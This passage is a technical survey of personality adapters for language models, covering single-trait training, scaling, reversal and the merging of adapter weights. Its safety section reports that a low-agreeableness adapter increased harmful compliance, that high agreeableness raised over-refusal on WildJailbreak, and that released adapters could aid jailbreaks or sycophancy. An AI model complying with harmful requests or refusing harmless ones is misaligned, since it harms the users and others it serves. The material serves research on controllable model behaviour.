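Maiya and colleagues trained whole characters, so their adapters can't show whether one trait can be changed without changing the rest of the character. Baines and colleagues applied the same two-stage procedure, open character training, to one trait at a time. For *Persona Cartography*, published in July 2026, they trained the ten Big Five adapters and the control adapter introduced earlier. They then scaled, reversed and summed the adapters and looked for side effects. Their results bear on all five tests of modularity, but provide much less evidence on some than on others.

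### Two answers from one teacher

Each adapter's constitution states that the assistant is like someone at one end of the target trait, is unlike someone at the other end, and does not vary on the remaining four traits. The details come from standard definitions of the traits and their facets. One line for low conscientiousness describes an assistant that is "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting".

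In Maiya and colleagues' training pairs, the two answers differed in character and also came from different models. Baines and colleagues' main change to the procedure was to have the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, write the rejected answer as well as the chosen one. They report that this gave a cleaner direction of change, reduced the correlations between traits, and helped the adapters for raising and lowering a trait push in opposite directions.

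The DPO loss may explain this, since it depends only on how much more training raises the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. If one teacher writes both answers, its usual length and phrasing appear in both, and learning to imitate them barely changes this gap. The trait appears only in the chosen answer, so learning it widens the gap. This protection applies only to the first stage of training, because in the second stage the model imitates its own self-descriptions and there are no rejected answers to cancel out what every transcript has in common.

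Baines and colleagues also tried highly tailored constitutions and student-written rejected answers, but simple constitutions with two teacher-written answers worked best. When they used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher instead of GLM 4.5 Air, the adapters behaved essentially the same. This is some evidence that the adapters don't depend on one teacher's quirks, although the comparison used only multiple-choice tests.

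### Which tests each model had

The team trained adapters for six models with 4 to 32 billion weights, but ran the full set of tests on only one model.

| Model | Trait measures | Ability measures | Other behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TRAIT questionnaire and a judge of free text | MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, coherence | Harmful compliance, jailbreaks, over-refusal, wrongful apologies, drift |
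| Gemma-3-27B-IT | TRAIT questionnaire | MMLU | Frustration |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, Gemma-3-12B-IT, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B | TRAIT questionnaire | MMLU | None |

TRAIT is a multiple-choice self-report test for language models, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Baines and colleagues calibrated the judge, a language model, against a panel of judges validated by humans.

The abstract of *Persona Cartography* states its main findings for all six models, but for five of the models the evidence on the traits themselves is self-report, which may not match behaviour. A model can also fail TRAIT because it was trained to be talkative and doesn't answer with a single letter, or because many of the questions suit a person better than an assistant.

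A larger follow-up offers some reassurance about the TRAIT questionnaire. The *persona-curvature wiki* (2026) documents 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B, each trained on one trait word, such as an adjective from a standard Big Five list. *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), from the same project, reports that TRAIT scores separated adapters for the high and low ends of all five traits. A standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire separated them for only two traits, largely because the model agreed with almost every item.

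The follow-up needs some caution because the draft is unpublished and unreviewed, some of its experiments were still running, and Claude compiled the wiki from the project's files. It is also not fully independent, since the wiki lists a review by David Africa, a name that also appears in the author list of *Persona Cartography*. But it gives numbers where Baines and colleagues mostly give plots, and it tests some of the same claims on a different model.

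### Ten adapters, one trait each

On Llama, all ten adapters shifted their target traits in the intended direction, both in the judge's scores and in the model's self-reports. Each adapter shifted its target trait more than any other, with little or no loss of ability. The adapters therefore succeed at installation but do less well on containment, because the other traits shifted too.

The persona-curvature project retrained the ten adapters for Qwen3.5-4B from the original constitutions, using only the first stage of training. The figures below come from *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026). Each is the change in a trait as a percentage of the distance left to the end of a judge's seven-point scale, so 100% would mean reaching the end.

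| Adapter trained to | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Raise extraversion | +64% | Agreeableness +39% |
| Lower extraversion | −21% | Neuroticism −27% |
| Raise agreeableness | +60% | Openness −27% |
| Lower agreeableness | −36% | Extraversion −11% |
| Raise conscientiousness | +35% | Neuroticism −8%, openness −8% |
| Lower conscientiousness | −48% | Neuroticism +33% |
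| Raise neuroticism | +26% | Conscientiousness −22% |
| Lower neuroticism | −10% | Openness −15% |
| Raise openness | +68% | Conscientiousness −35% |
| Lower openness | −23% | Agreeableness −16% |

Each of the ten adapters shifted its target trait in the intended direction, and eight shifted that trait more than any other. Of the other two, the low-extraversion adapter had a larger effect on calmness than on reserve, and the low-neuroticism adapter had little effect on any trait. Each row is based on one adapter and 24 prompts, so a gap of a few points may be noise, but the larger gaps are less likely to be. For example, the high-extraversion adapter also made the model noticeably more agreeable.

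Baines and colleagues suggest that such leaks may occur because the teacher model associates some traits with others and writes those associations into the training pairs, or because the student learned them from its original training data. The five traits are also somewhat correlated in people. If a link between extraversion and warmth comes from human writing, a better training method may not remove it.

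### Turning the strength up and down

*Persona Cartography* reports that the target trait moves "largely monotonically with scale", so a larger multiplier s generally gives more of the trait. This is enough for the trait to count as adjustable, but the shift is not necessarily proportional to s, so setting s to 0.5 may not produce half the shift seen at s = 1.

Raising s can also change the kind of effect an adapter has. As a robustness check, Baines and colleagues ran their procedure on talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930. They had to rewrite the constitutions in the language of the period, so that the AI assistant became "a correspondent of the year 1928". Not every adapter worked, but the one for low conscientiousness did. They asked the model how one resists a place or habit that proves a persistent distraction. At a scale of 0, talkie's advice included hunting and fishing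 as a cure for gambling. At 1.5 it complained in the first person about its own comfort, and at 2 its complete answer was "by not going back." That last reply is arguably careless, but it is also so close to no reply that a judge would have trouble telling whether it was scoring carelessness or the lack of an answer.

To test whether the effect lasts through a conversation, Baines and colleagues lowered Llama's openness in three ways and measured it over 15 turns. A system prompt worked at first, but openness drifted back to its usual level. The adapter kept it steadily low, as did activation capping, which limits how far the model's activations can move along a chosen direction. The text stayed slightly more coherent with the adapter than with capping. The researchers call the results promising but in need of more work, because they had not matched the strengths of the three methods and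 each condition had only two sets of ten conversations.

### Setting an exact intensity

A user who wants a model to be "70% extraverted" has to find the right value of s by trial. The scaling method in *Personality Vector* (2025) subtracts the original model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and multiplies the difference by a coefficient. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) object that a person has to set this coefficient by hand and that the method assumes a linear relation between weights and personality.

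Their alternative uses the training run as the scale. They train a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-14B on question-and-answer pairs that show one trait, and save a copy after every training step. Early copies show a little of the trait and later ones show more, with some fluctuation. The traits come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular questionnaire that sorts people along four either/or pairs, such as extraversion/introversion and thinking/feeling.

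Each saved copy answers MBTI questions on a five-point scale. Strong agreement with one side of a pair gives that side 2 points, mild agreement gives it 1, and a neutral answer gives none. The intensity of a trait is its share of all the points:

P = 100 × S(target) / [S(target) + S(opposite)]

Chen and Pan discard copies from unstable stretches of training and keep a set of N that spans the range of intensities. A small neural network then takes the requested intensity as its input and produces a weight for each copy. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The adapter that the model finally uses is the weighted average:

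ΔW = w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + … + w_NΔW_N

The network learns by trial and error. It proposes weights, the model answers the questionnaire with the resulting adapter, and the network receives a reward that falls quickly as the measured intensity moves away from the requested intensity. The results below for Qwen3-14B are averages over the eight sides of the four pairs. The error is in percentage points, and a correlation of 1 would mean that measured intensity rises linearly with requested intensity.

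| Method | Average error | Correlation with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a percentage in the prompt (PersonaLLM) | 24.46 | 0.17 |
| Scaling a weight difference (*Personality Vector*) | 11.36 | 0.62 |
| Using the single nearest saved copy | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Mixing saved copies (*Fusian*) | 6.79 | 0.88 |

The results of scaling vary widely by trait. The correlation between requested intensity and score was 0.84 for both thinking and feeling but −0.15 for intuition, so a trait does not always follow its coefficient. This doesn't contradict the finding in *Persona Cartography*, because the method, questionnaire and model all differ.

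*Fusian*'s precision is less impressive than it looks. First, P measures how one-sided the answers are and ignores how strong they are. A model that answers 49 questions neutrally and leans slightly towards extraversion on one scores 100% extraverted, while a model that strongly takes the extraverted side on 40 questions and the introverted side on 10 scores 80%. Second, Chen and Pan used the same 50 questions per pair to train the network and to evaluate it, so the network could have learned which mixtures give the right total on those questions without learning much about extraversion in conversation.

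Mixing copies is also more limited than scaling. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is always an average of points along one training run. Unlike multiplying by an arbitrary s, mixing doesn't let the user push the trait beyond what training reached or reverse it.

### Multiplying an adapter by −1

Subtracting the update that a high-neuroticism adapter normally adds to a model should make the model less neurotic than it was, and Baines and colleagues found that it does. On a test of frustration, described below, their reversed high-neuroticism adapter had an effect similar to that of their low-neuroticism adapter, and the reversed low-neuroticism adapter had an effect similar to that of the high-neuroticism one.

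This did not have to happen. Suppose that the high-neuroticism adapter contains a part t that is specific to the trait and a part p that the training procedure adds whatever the trait is. The low-neuroticism adapter then contains roughly −t and the same p:

high adapter = t + p
low adapter = −t + p
reversed high adapter = −t − p

The last two differ by 2p, so they will have the same effect only on behaviour that p barely affects. This is a simplification, because behaviour is not a linear function of the weights. The match on frustration suggests that p affects frustration less than t does, but the two could still differ on any other behaviour.

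The opposition also appears in the weights. When the team joined all of an adapter's updates into one long vector, each raising adapter pointed partly away from its lowering counterpart. In the first four of the main directions along which the ten vectors differ, each raising adapter lay on the other side of the original model from its counterpart. This pattern did not appear when the student wrote the rejected answers.

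Side effects don't reverse as neatly as traits do. The persona-curvature project built a direction for each trait by averaging the adapters for words at its high end and subtracting the average for words at its low end, which cancels any p they share. It then added each direction to Qwen3.5-4B or subtracted it. Each dose was about the size of one ordinary adapter, on the scale given in *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, a page on the project's companion site that corrects an earlier factor-of-two error in describing the dose.

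In every case the target trait rose when the project added its direction and fell when the project subtracted it. Conscientiousness, however, fell whether the project added or subtracted the direction for any of the other four traits. According to the tables in *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)*, it fell by 9% when the project added the extraversion direction and by 23% when it subtracted it. The corresponding drops were 20% and 29% for agreeableness, and 8% and 42% for openness. If the weights had a simple linear effect on behaviour, conscientiousness would have risen in one direction and fallen in the other.

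One explanation is that the original model already scores 5.6 out of 7 on conscientiousness, because its developers trained it to be a careful assistant. Almost any change to the model would then make it less careful. If so, the drop in conscientiousness comes from changing the model at all and has little to do with how the traits relate to each other.

### Adding adapters together

When the adapters for low conscientiousness and high extraversion were combined, as described earlier, each target trait ended up close to the level its adapter had produced alone. Baines and colleagues also combined the adapters for high openness and high neuroticism at many strengths, including negative ones, and found that they could set the two traits relatively independently. The abstract of *Persona Cartography* describes the adapters as combining "approximately additively".

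The accuracy of this approximation depends on what one measures. The persona-curvature project tested ten mixtures of its five trait directions and compared the judged effect of each mixture with the sum of the separate effects. *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* reports that the mixtures differed from that sum by a median of 53% of its size, two and a half times what noise in the judging would explain. It concludes that weight arithmetic does not give independent behavioural controls.

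The two findings can both be right. *Persona Cartography*'s clearest examples concern the targeted traits, and even there the untargeted traits were hard to predict. Those examples also come from a larger model and a different judge. A user who wants a model to be more extraverted and less conscientious will probably get both changes, but knowing the model's whole personality requires measuring it.

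Combining five adapters can also reduce accuracy. For each of five traits, the team attached either the raising or the lowering adapter to Llama at a random strength, then measured MMLU accuracy. All the adapters have updates of about the same size, so the sum of the five strengths indicates how much the model has changed. Accuracy probably doesn't fall much up to a sum of about 2. Above that, a loss is much more likely, though its size depends on which adapters are used.

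Five adapters at full strength add up to 5, so staying within the limit of 2 means running each at an average strength of 0.4. On an 8-billion-weight model, a user can have one or two strong traits or five mild ones, and making all five strong at once will probably reduce the model's ability somewhat. Baines and colleagues found that larger models lose much less MMLU accuracy. They think it may be possible to combine many more than five adapters in these models, but have not yet tested this.

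The division into t and p gives another reason for caution. Each adapter has its own trait but the same p, so the sum of five adapters at full strength contains five times whatever the procedure adds. A side effect too small to notice in one adapter could become obvious in the sum.

### How little of the adapter the trait needs

When Baines and colleagues reduced their rank-64 adapters to rank one, both the trait shift and the model's general performance held up. A rank-one adapter has a separate update for each matrix it modifies, so it can still affect the model in many places.

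This makes a trait easier to inspect or store. If the 63 discarded directions carried the side effects, reducing the rank would also improve containment, and a small adapter would be closer to a pure trait. The team leaves open whether the reduction has drawbacks and whether some traits need more directions than others. Comparing the harmful-compliance and apology rates at rank 64 and rank one would help answer these questions.

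### Calming a frustrated model

Most of these experiments add a trait that the model lacked. Gemma-3-27B-IT, by contrast, already expressed frustration with unsolvable puzzles, as Soligo and colleagues had discovered. In one conversation it wrote "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP" and called the puzzle flawed.

Baines and colleagues recreated the situation using impossible problems and eight-turn conversations. A judge model scored each response for frustration, and the team recorded the average score and the share of responses scoring above 5. They ran the model alone, with the control adapter, and with the high- and low-neuroticism adapters at several strengths, including negative ones.

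The high-neuroticism adapter made Gemma's frustration worse, and an operator could reduce it either by reversing that adapter or by attaching the low-neuroticism one. Both methods suppress the frustration, as the first section defines suppression, so it returns when the operator removes the adapter.

The result is nonetheless more persuasive than a higher score on a questionnaire, because the constitutions describe a general trait and the team measured a specific behaviour in an unusual situation that someone else had discovered. The adapter's effect therefore extends beyond calm answers to questions about calmness, as a trait's effect should.

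The control adapter also changed Gemma's frustration, so part of the improvement may come from the training procedure. The frustration score measures only the tone of the answers, so a calmer Gemma could score low whether it said that the puzzle has no solution or offered a wrong solution.

### Side effects on safety

The same generality is a problem when the trait carries over to behaviour that nobody meant to change. For example, the low-agreeableness adapter increased harmful compliance on a test called CoCoNot, as noted in the first section. An assistant with less concern for others has less reason to turn down a harmful request, even though one might expect a disagreeable assistant to refuse more.

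Raising agreeableness has the opposite drawback. Baines and colleagues tested the adapters on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training and harmless requests that look suspicious. With the high-agreeableness adapter, Llama complied with fewer of the harmful requests but also refused more of the harmless ones. None of the ten adapters, used alone, reduced harmful compliance while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. Raising conscientiousness made little difference to either rate.

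Combining the adapters for high agreeableness and high conscientiousness, at adjusted strengths, worked better. The model complied with harmful requests less often and refused harmless ones only slightly more often. Baines and colleagues call this the important result and present it as evidence that changing two traits at once can lead to a better persona.

The setting is useful, but the explanation is open to doubt. If the adapters' effects simply added, the combination should have kept the extra refusals that agreeableness causes, because conscientiousness removes almost none of them. Either the two adapters interact, so their effects are not additive here, or reducing the strength of the agreeableness adapter was enough to avoid the extra refusals. Running that adapter alone at the same reduced strength would distinguish these possibilities.

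Anyone who can download the adapters can also use them in the harmful direction. The team acknowledges that the adapters could help with jailbreaks or make a model more sycophantic, but argues that the added danger is small because people can already fine-tune these open models for such purposes.

### What the control adapter changes

The most awkward result comes from the control adapter, which had no trait to install. As the first section described, it had almost as large an effect as the high-agreeableness adapter on how often Llama apologises for mistakes it hasn't made. It also affected how much frustration Gemma expressed.

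The difference that an adapter makes to a model is the sum of two differences:

(adapter − original) = (adapter − control) + (control − original)

Only the first term on the right can be due to the trait. Suppose the agreeableness adapter changed the apology rate by 20 percentage points and the control changed it by 17. Someone who compared the adapter only with the untouched model would attribute all 20 points to agreeableness, although only 3 are specific to it.

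Even the 3 would be uncertain, because the control's instruction not to vary may have taught it a distinct manner. A cleaner control would use ordinary training pairs with the preference scrambled. The persona-curvature project trained a hundred adapters this way, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs so that the text stayed the same but favoured neither end of the trait. According to *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)*, the scrambled adapters lacked the organised pattern that relates the real adapters to one another. That result concerns the weights. Measuring how often models with the scrambled adapters apologise would show the procedure's effect on behaviour.

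The shared effect may come from the second stage of training, when the models imitate their own self-descriptions. The same draft reports that all 134 adapters acquired one common direction in this stage, which accounts for 15% of each second-stage adapter's squared size. Adding only this direction to the original model shifted its answers from practical advice towards first-person remarks such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now", and raised the share of first-person, in-character answers from zero to 46%. Talkie's turn from advice to complaints about its own comfort looks like the same effect, though it is a single example. The project had not finished testing whether training on self-descriptions without any trait would also produce the direction.

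Baines and colleagues looked for a shared component in their own ten adapters and found a direction in weight space that separates the original model from all of them. By itself this proves little, because any ten independent vectors lie at the same distance from zero along some direction. The team then tried to make purer trait adapters by shifting them along this direction, but the adapters lost their traits. Nobody has yet managed to remove whatever the training procedure contributes to an adapter and keep the rest.

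It is therefore misleading to call an adapter a trait. An adapter holds everything that a training run taught the model, and the named trait is one of its effects. The trait may not be the main cause of some behaviours, such as wrongful apologies. Claims about the difference between two opposite adapters are easier to defend, because both adapters went through the same procedure. If one makes the model apologise more than the other does, the procedure alone can't explain the gap.

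Two adapters can evidently encode the same trait in weights that look unrelated. In persona-shattering-lasr's *20Feb n+ (neuroticism-increasing) LoRA adapters*, four rank-4 adapters for Llama were trained identically except for their random starting weights. The average cosine similarity between them is about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The random starting point probably explains much of this low similarity, since a low-rank adapter can use only a few directions and each run begins with different ones. The persona-curvature project retrained adapters for 40 of its traits from a new starting point and found an even lower similarity, 0.018, yet the relations among the 40 traits were almost unchanged.

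### Factors without human labels

Some of the leakage might come from the choice of traits. The Big Five summarise how people differ, and a language model's behaviour may vary along other dimensions. If so, an adapter for agreeableness would change several of those dimensions at once.

This is why Baines and colleagues looked for dimensions in the model's own behaviour. They found the four factors named in the first section: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They simulated conversations of 15 turns each, using 25 types of user and 100 scenarios. After each conversation, the model answered the 72 questions, choosing between two options for each. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying scores that could explain which answers tend to go together.

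Answers to the questions within each factor were reasonably consistent, with Cronbach's alpha between 0.72 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect consistency. The factors also partly reappeared when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered the questionnaire instead of Llama. They still depend on which questions people chose to ask and which situations they chose to simulate, so a trait that none of the 72 questions covers can't appear as a factor.

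The persona-curvature project applied factor analysis to the weights of its 134 adapters and found five factors, which it calls warmth, competence, fearful withdrawal, arousal and imagination. Their agreement with the Big Five was between 0.41 and 0.68, on a measure where researchers usually ask for at least 0.85. The factors therefore resemble the Big Five only loosely, even though the project trained the adapters on words that psychologists chose to represent those traits.

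If the leaks came mainly from human labels, adapters for the discovered factors should leak less. Baines and colleagues trained one adapter to raise initiative, the factor that explained the most variation, and another to lower it. The raising adapter worked, but the lowering adapter was weaker and less specific, and both reduced epistemic caution. If caution were simply correlated with initiative, the two adapters should have moved it in opposite directions. The fall in both cases looks more like the falls in conscientiousness on Qwen, or like another effect of the training procedure, and choosing a better trait would not fix either.

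## Why combined adapters sometimes interfere

When a model has two Big Five adapters attached, each roughly keeps its effect on its own trait, but the traits neither adapter targets change in ways that are hard to predict. Part of the explanation is that some of the several operations called "combining" damage the adapters. The rest is that even an exact sum of two weight changes need not produce the sum of their effects on behaviour.

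### Task arithmetic

The idea of adding weight changes comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced for fine-tuned models in general. It treats the weight difference from fine-tuning on a task, taken over all the matrices of the model at once, as a task vector τ. To make one model for several tasks, as *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) sets out, a researcher adds the vectors to the original weights θ₀, each with its own coefficient c:

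θ = θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + …

Subtracting a task vector is supposed to remove the task, and Baines and colleagues applied the same idea to a trait by multiplying an adapter by −1.

Adding task vectors works well if they have weight disentanglement, which *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes as each vector influencing the model only on its own task. The paper warns that simple addition is otherwise prone to interference. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) treats disentanglement as a property of a set of task vectors, so an adapter can combine cleanly with one partner and badly with another. Testing an adapter alone therefore can't show whether it will combine well with others.

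If a model's output were a linear function of its weights, the effects of two task vectors would add exactly. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced models with linear approximations around their original weights and found that the approximations were more disentangled than the non-linear models. Fine-tuning within the approximation from the start also made task arithmetic work better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary trait adapters don't have this advantage, because they change a non-linear model.

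The definition of disentanglement is also hard to apply to personality. It assigns each task its own inputs, so a vector for sorting complaints should do nothing when the model translates a recipe. But a warmth adapter and a caution adapter both act on nearly every reply. Combining traits requires their effects to add up on the same input, which disentanglement does not guarantee.

### Sums, averages and choices

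Suppose two adapters for the same matrix have the updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, with the same scaling factor α/r. The most faithful way to combine them is to add the products:

ΔW = (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

The result still fits in one adapter file. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ gives two larger matrices whose product is exactly this sum. Their ranks add, so two rank-32 adapters become one of rank 64.

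Averaging the factors before multiplying them does something else:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each trained update now has a quarter of its strength, and there are two extra products, called cross terms. One of these, B₁A₂, responds to the same inputs as the second adapter but produces the first adapter's output, a pairing that no training run created or tested.

*Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) demonstrates the problem by merging an adapter with a shuffled copy of itself. The r columns of B and the r rows of A can go in any order, as long as both use the same order, and BA stays the same. At rank two, let B have columns b₁ and b₂ and let A have rows a₁ and a₂, so the update is b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. If someone swaps the order in a copy and averages the factors of the two versions, the result is

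½(b₁ + b₂)(a₁ + a₂)

This matrix has rank one instead of two, and half of its terms are the mismatched products b₁a₂ and b₂a₁. Averaging two copies of the same adapter has therefore changed what it does, and the change depends on the arbitrary order of its components.

The practical effect of the cross terms is less clear. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging A and B separately typically lowers average performance by over 10% compared with merging the products, and attributes the loss to the cross terms. But averaging the factors also weakens the trained updates, which may explain part of the loss. *Mostly Reading* (2026) isolates the effect of the cross terms by comparing merges with and without them, giving the trained updates equal weight in both. The cross terms lowered performance by about ten points on a set of eight vision tasks, but made little difference to adapters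 that each stored the content of documents.

A third operation chooses the adapters, or their strengths, separately for each input x:

ΔW(x) = (α/r)[w₁(x)B₁A₁ + w₂(x)B₂A₂]

If one of the weights is 1 and the other is 0, only one adapter acts on that input. This is usually called routing.

The name of a merging method does not reliably identify the operation used. In *LoRI* (2025), "linear merging" means adding the factors, which creates cross terms. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) also describes its merging as linear, but it combines the complete updates, which creates no cross terms.

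### A worked example with two layers

Two adapters can interfere even when their updates are summed exactly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the residual stream is three numbers long and starts at x = (1, 0, 0), and that the frozen layers add nothing, so only the adapters change the stream. Both adapters have rank one.

The first adapter, in layer 1, reads the direction a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and writes the direction b₁ = (0, 2, 0). To read, it multiplies the matching entries of a₁ and x and adds the results. This gives a₁·x = 1, so the adapter adds 1 × b₁ to the stream, which becomes (1, 2, 0).

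The second adapter, in layer 2, reads along a₂ = (1, 0.5, 0) and writes along b₂ = (0, 0, 1). On its own, it reads 1 from the original stream and adds 1 to the third number. With the first adapter attached, it reads 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and adds 2. The separate changes sum to (0, 2, 1), but the two adapters together produce (0, 2, 2).

In general, the combined change is

b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + b₂(a₂·b₁)(a₁·x)

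The first two terms are the adapters' separate effects. The last term is their interaction, and its size depends on a₂·b₁, the overlap between the first adapter's output direction and the second adapter's input direction. Changing only the second entry of a₂ gives three different outcomes.

| Direction the second adapter reads | Overlap a₂·b₁ | Its effect alone | Its effect with the first adapter |
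|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −0.5, 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first adapter can therefore double the second one's effect, leave it unchanged or cancel it. The adapters modify different matrices, so their weights don't conflict, and their outputs are orthogonal (b₁·b₂ = 0). *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) describes a method that makes the outputs of two adapters orthogonal within a layer, and presents this as eliminating interference. The adapters in the example meet that condition but still interact, because the second one's input includes the first one's output from a layer earlier.

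Halving the strength of both adapters halves their separate effects but cuts the interaction to a quarter, which is one reason to expect mild mixtures to be more additive than strong ones. This expectation fits the finding that combining five Big Five adapters did little harm to Llama's exam accuracy until their total strength passed about 2, though that finding doesn't show that interactions caused the harm.

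A real adapter modifies many layers, and the frozen layers transform its output before that output reaches another adapter. These transformations can make two adapters interact even when their directions don't overlap. Suppose a frozen unit does nothing until its input passes 1. If two adapters each add 0.6 to an input that starts at 0, neither activates the unit alone, but together they raise the input to 1.2 and activate it.

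*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that merging four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%. Accuracy on harder mathematics fell only from 15.4% to 14.2%. When each update was halved, accuracy on school mathematics stayed within a standard error of the original score. Weaker interactions between adapters could explain the recovery, but halving the updates would also reduce any damage that each adapter does alone.

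Some of the damage that people attribute to merging comes from defective adapters. In the same experiments, including one defective adapter among the four roughly doubled the loss on school mathematics, to 21.7 points. An adapter that fails alone will also fail when merged, so each one needs its own test before anyone attributes the damage to merging.

### Two facts that don't make a third

In *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) give the most sceptical account of combining adapters. They ask researchers to stop inventing new ways to merge or route adapters until it is clear when reuse works. They test whether a model can link facts learned by separate adapters. For example, one adapter learns that Narik's spouse is Frosk, another learns that Frosk was born in Zint, and the model with both adapters is asked where Narik's spouse was born.

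They first analyse a transformer with one layer, in which training changes only the output matrix W. Let v be the activation vector that reaches W on the prompt about Narik's spouse. The original model gives the old answer, so Wv = old, where "old" is a vector with a 1 in the entry for that answer. The update has to make (W + ΔW)v = new, which means that ΔWv = new − old. Many rank-one matrices satisfy this, but training also penalises large weights, and the smallest solution is

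ΔW = (new − old)vᵀ / ‖v‖²

This adapter measures how far the activation points along v and adds an output that favours the new answer over the old one. It has stored a response to one prompt and contains no representation of Frosk as a person that the model could use to answer other questions about Frosk.

Now someone sums the two adapters and asks for the birthplace of Narik's spouse. The activation for this prompt partly overlaps with both stored prompts, say 0.6 with the spouse prompt and 0.5 with the birthplace prompt. The first adapter adds 0.6 to the score for Frosk, and the second adds 0.5 to the score for Zint. The result mixes a person and a place, when the right answer is the place alone.

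Giving the second adapter a larger coefficient would make the model answer "Zint", but Chen and colleagues point out that the answer would be right for the wrong reason. If the second adapter also stores another person's birthplace, say Mumbai, then asking where Narik's spouse was born raises the scores of Zint and Mumbai equally. The question doesn't name the spouse, Frosk, so the adapter can't select Frosk's birthplace over the other person's.

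The proof covers only a one-layer model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious restriction because a chain of lookups needs a later layer to read what an earlier one wrote, as in the last term of the two-layer example. More layers make such a chain possible in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether real adapters ever learn one.

### The two-hop and mathematics experiments

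Chen and colleagues trained adapters on 100 such chains, with 50 phrasings of each question, for six models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The chains used either invented names or real names with false relationships, so that the models could not have learned the answers in earlier training. They combined the adapters by uniform averaging, which according to their formula averages the factors, or by Arrow, a routing method that weights each adapter by how closely the input matches the directions the adapter responds to.

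With one adapter per fact, no combination answered more than 8.8% of the two-step questions correctly. Adding a third adapter raised Arrow's accuracy to between 19% and 100%, but that adapter had been trained directly on the two-step answers.

The failure also occurs without combining adapters. Chen and colleagues trained a single adapter on both sets of facts, and it answered at most 10.9% of the two-step questions correctly, so keeping the facts in separate adapters can't be the main obstacle. Fine-tuned models seem to have trouble chaining new facts however the weights are organised.

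Adding worked examples to the adapters' training data helped much more. In these examples, the model first names the spouse and then gives the spouse's birthplace. They were about invented people who did not appear in the test. The results below use Arrow on the chains with real names.

| Training of the two adapters | Range of accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| One fact type each | 1% to 8.8% |
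| Plus worked examples in both | 73.5% to 95.1% |
| Plus the same examples without the written steps | 1% to 11.8% |
| Plus worked examples in only one | 8.8% to 35.3% |
| Plus worked examples using other pairs of relations | 43.1% to 92.2% |

The written steps probably matter because they split one hard question into two easy ones. Once the model has written "Frosk", the second adapter receives a prompt like those it trained on. The method of combination also matters, since uniform averaging reached at most 14.7% even with worked examples in both adapters.

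In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on school mathematics problems and another on versions with one extra clause, then tested the combination on versions with two extra clauses. With uniform averaging, a general Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 5% to 10%. Models specialised in mathematics got worse, falling from 47% to 24% at 1.5 billion weights and from 68% to 34% at 7 billion. Arrow did slightly worse than averaging in every case.

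This is weaker evidence of interference than it seems, because Chen and colleagues report no score for either adapter alone on the hardest problems. The training data may have caused the damage, as their own analysis suggests. The smaller mathematics model originally solved some problems by writing code, but the adapters were trained only on solutions in ordinary language. After the adapters were combined, the model wrote no code, and the share of answers with calculation errors rose from 29% to 56%.

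### Traits have to coexist

When a model chains facts from different adapters, the output of one adapter must become the input of another, but adapters for personality traits should mostly work independently. A model that is meant to be both warm and concise should show each trait about as strongly as it would alone, and any effect of one on the other is unwanted.

*Pause Recycling LoRAs* proves that summed adapters contribute a mixture of their separate outputs. This is a failure when a question has one correct answer, but a user who asks for warmth and concision wants a mixture of the two. In the two-layer example, chaining facts requires a useful overlap between a₂ and b₁, while coexisting traits work best with zero overlap, so an adapter method can be bad at chaining facts and still good at combining traits.

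The argument does apply to some role behaviour. Suppose one adapter has learned to recognise when a pupil is confused and another has learned to slow down and reassure. A good tutor chains these skills, reassuring the pupil because the pupil is confused. Adding the adapters might instead produce a tutor who is always somewhat reassuring.

### Combining sentiment and topic

In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026), Lorandi and Belz tested a simpler form of coexistence, with adapters that make a model continue a few opening words with a requested sentiment or on a requested topic. They trained the adapters with QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a model whose frozen weights are stored at low precision to save memory. For Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they trained three sentiment adapters on different collections of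 reviews and two topic adapters on news summaries and encyclopaedia entries. They used classifiers to check whether the generated text had the requested attribute.

One study compared three rules for combining adapters, which it called output summing, output averaging and weight averaging. Despite their names, the first two also combine weights, because each adapter's output at a matrix is its update multiplied by the input. Summing the outputs is therefore the same as adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Weight averaging differs in that it averages the factors A and B separately instead of combining whole updates.

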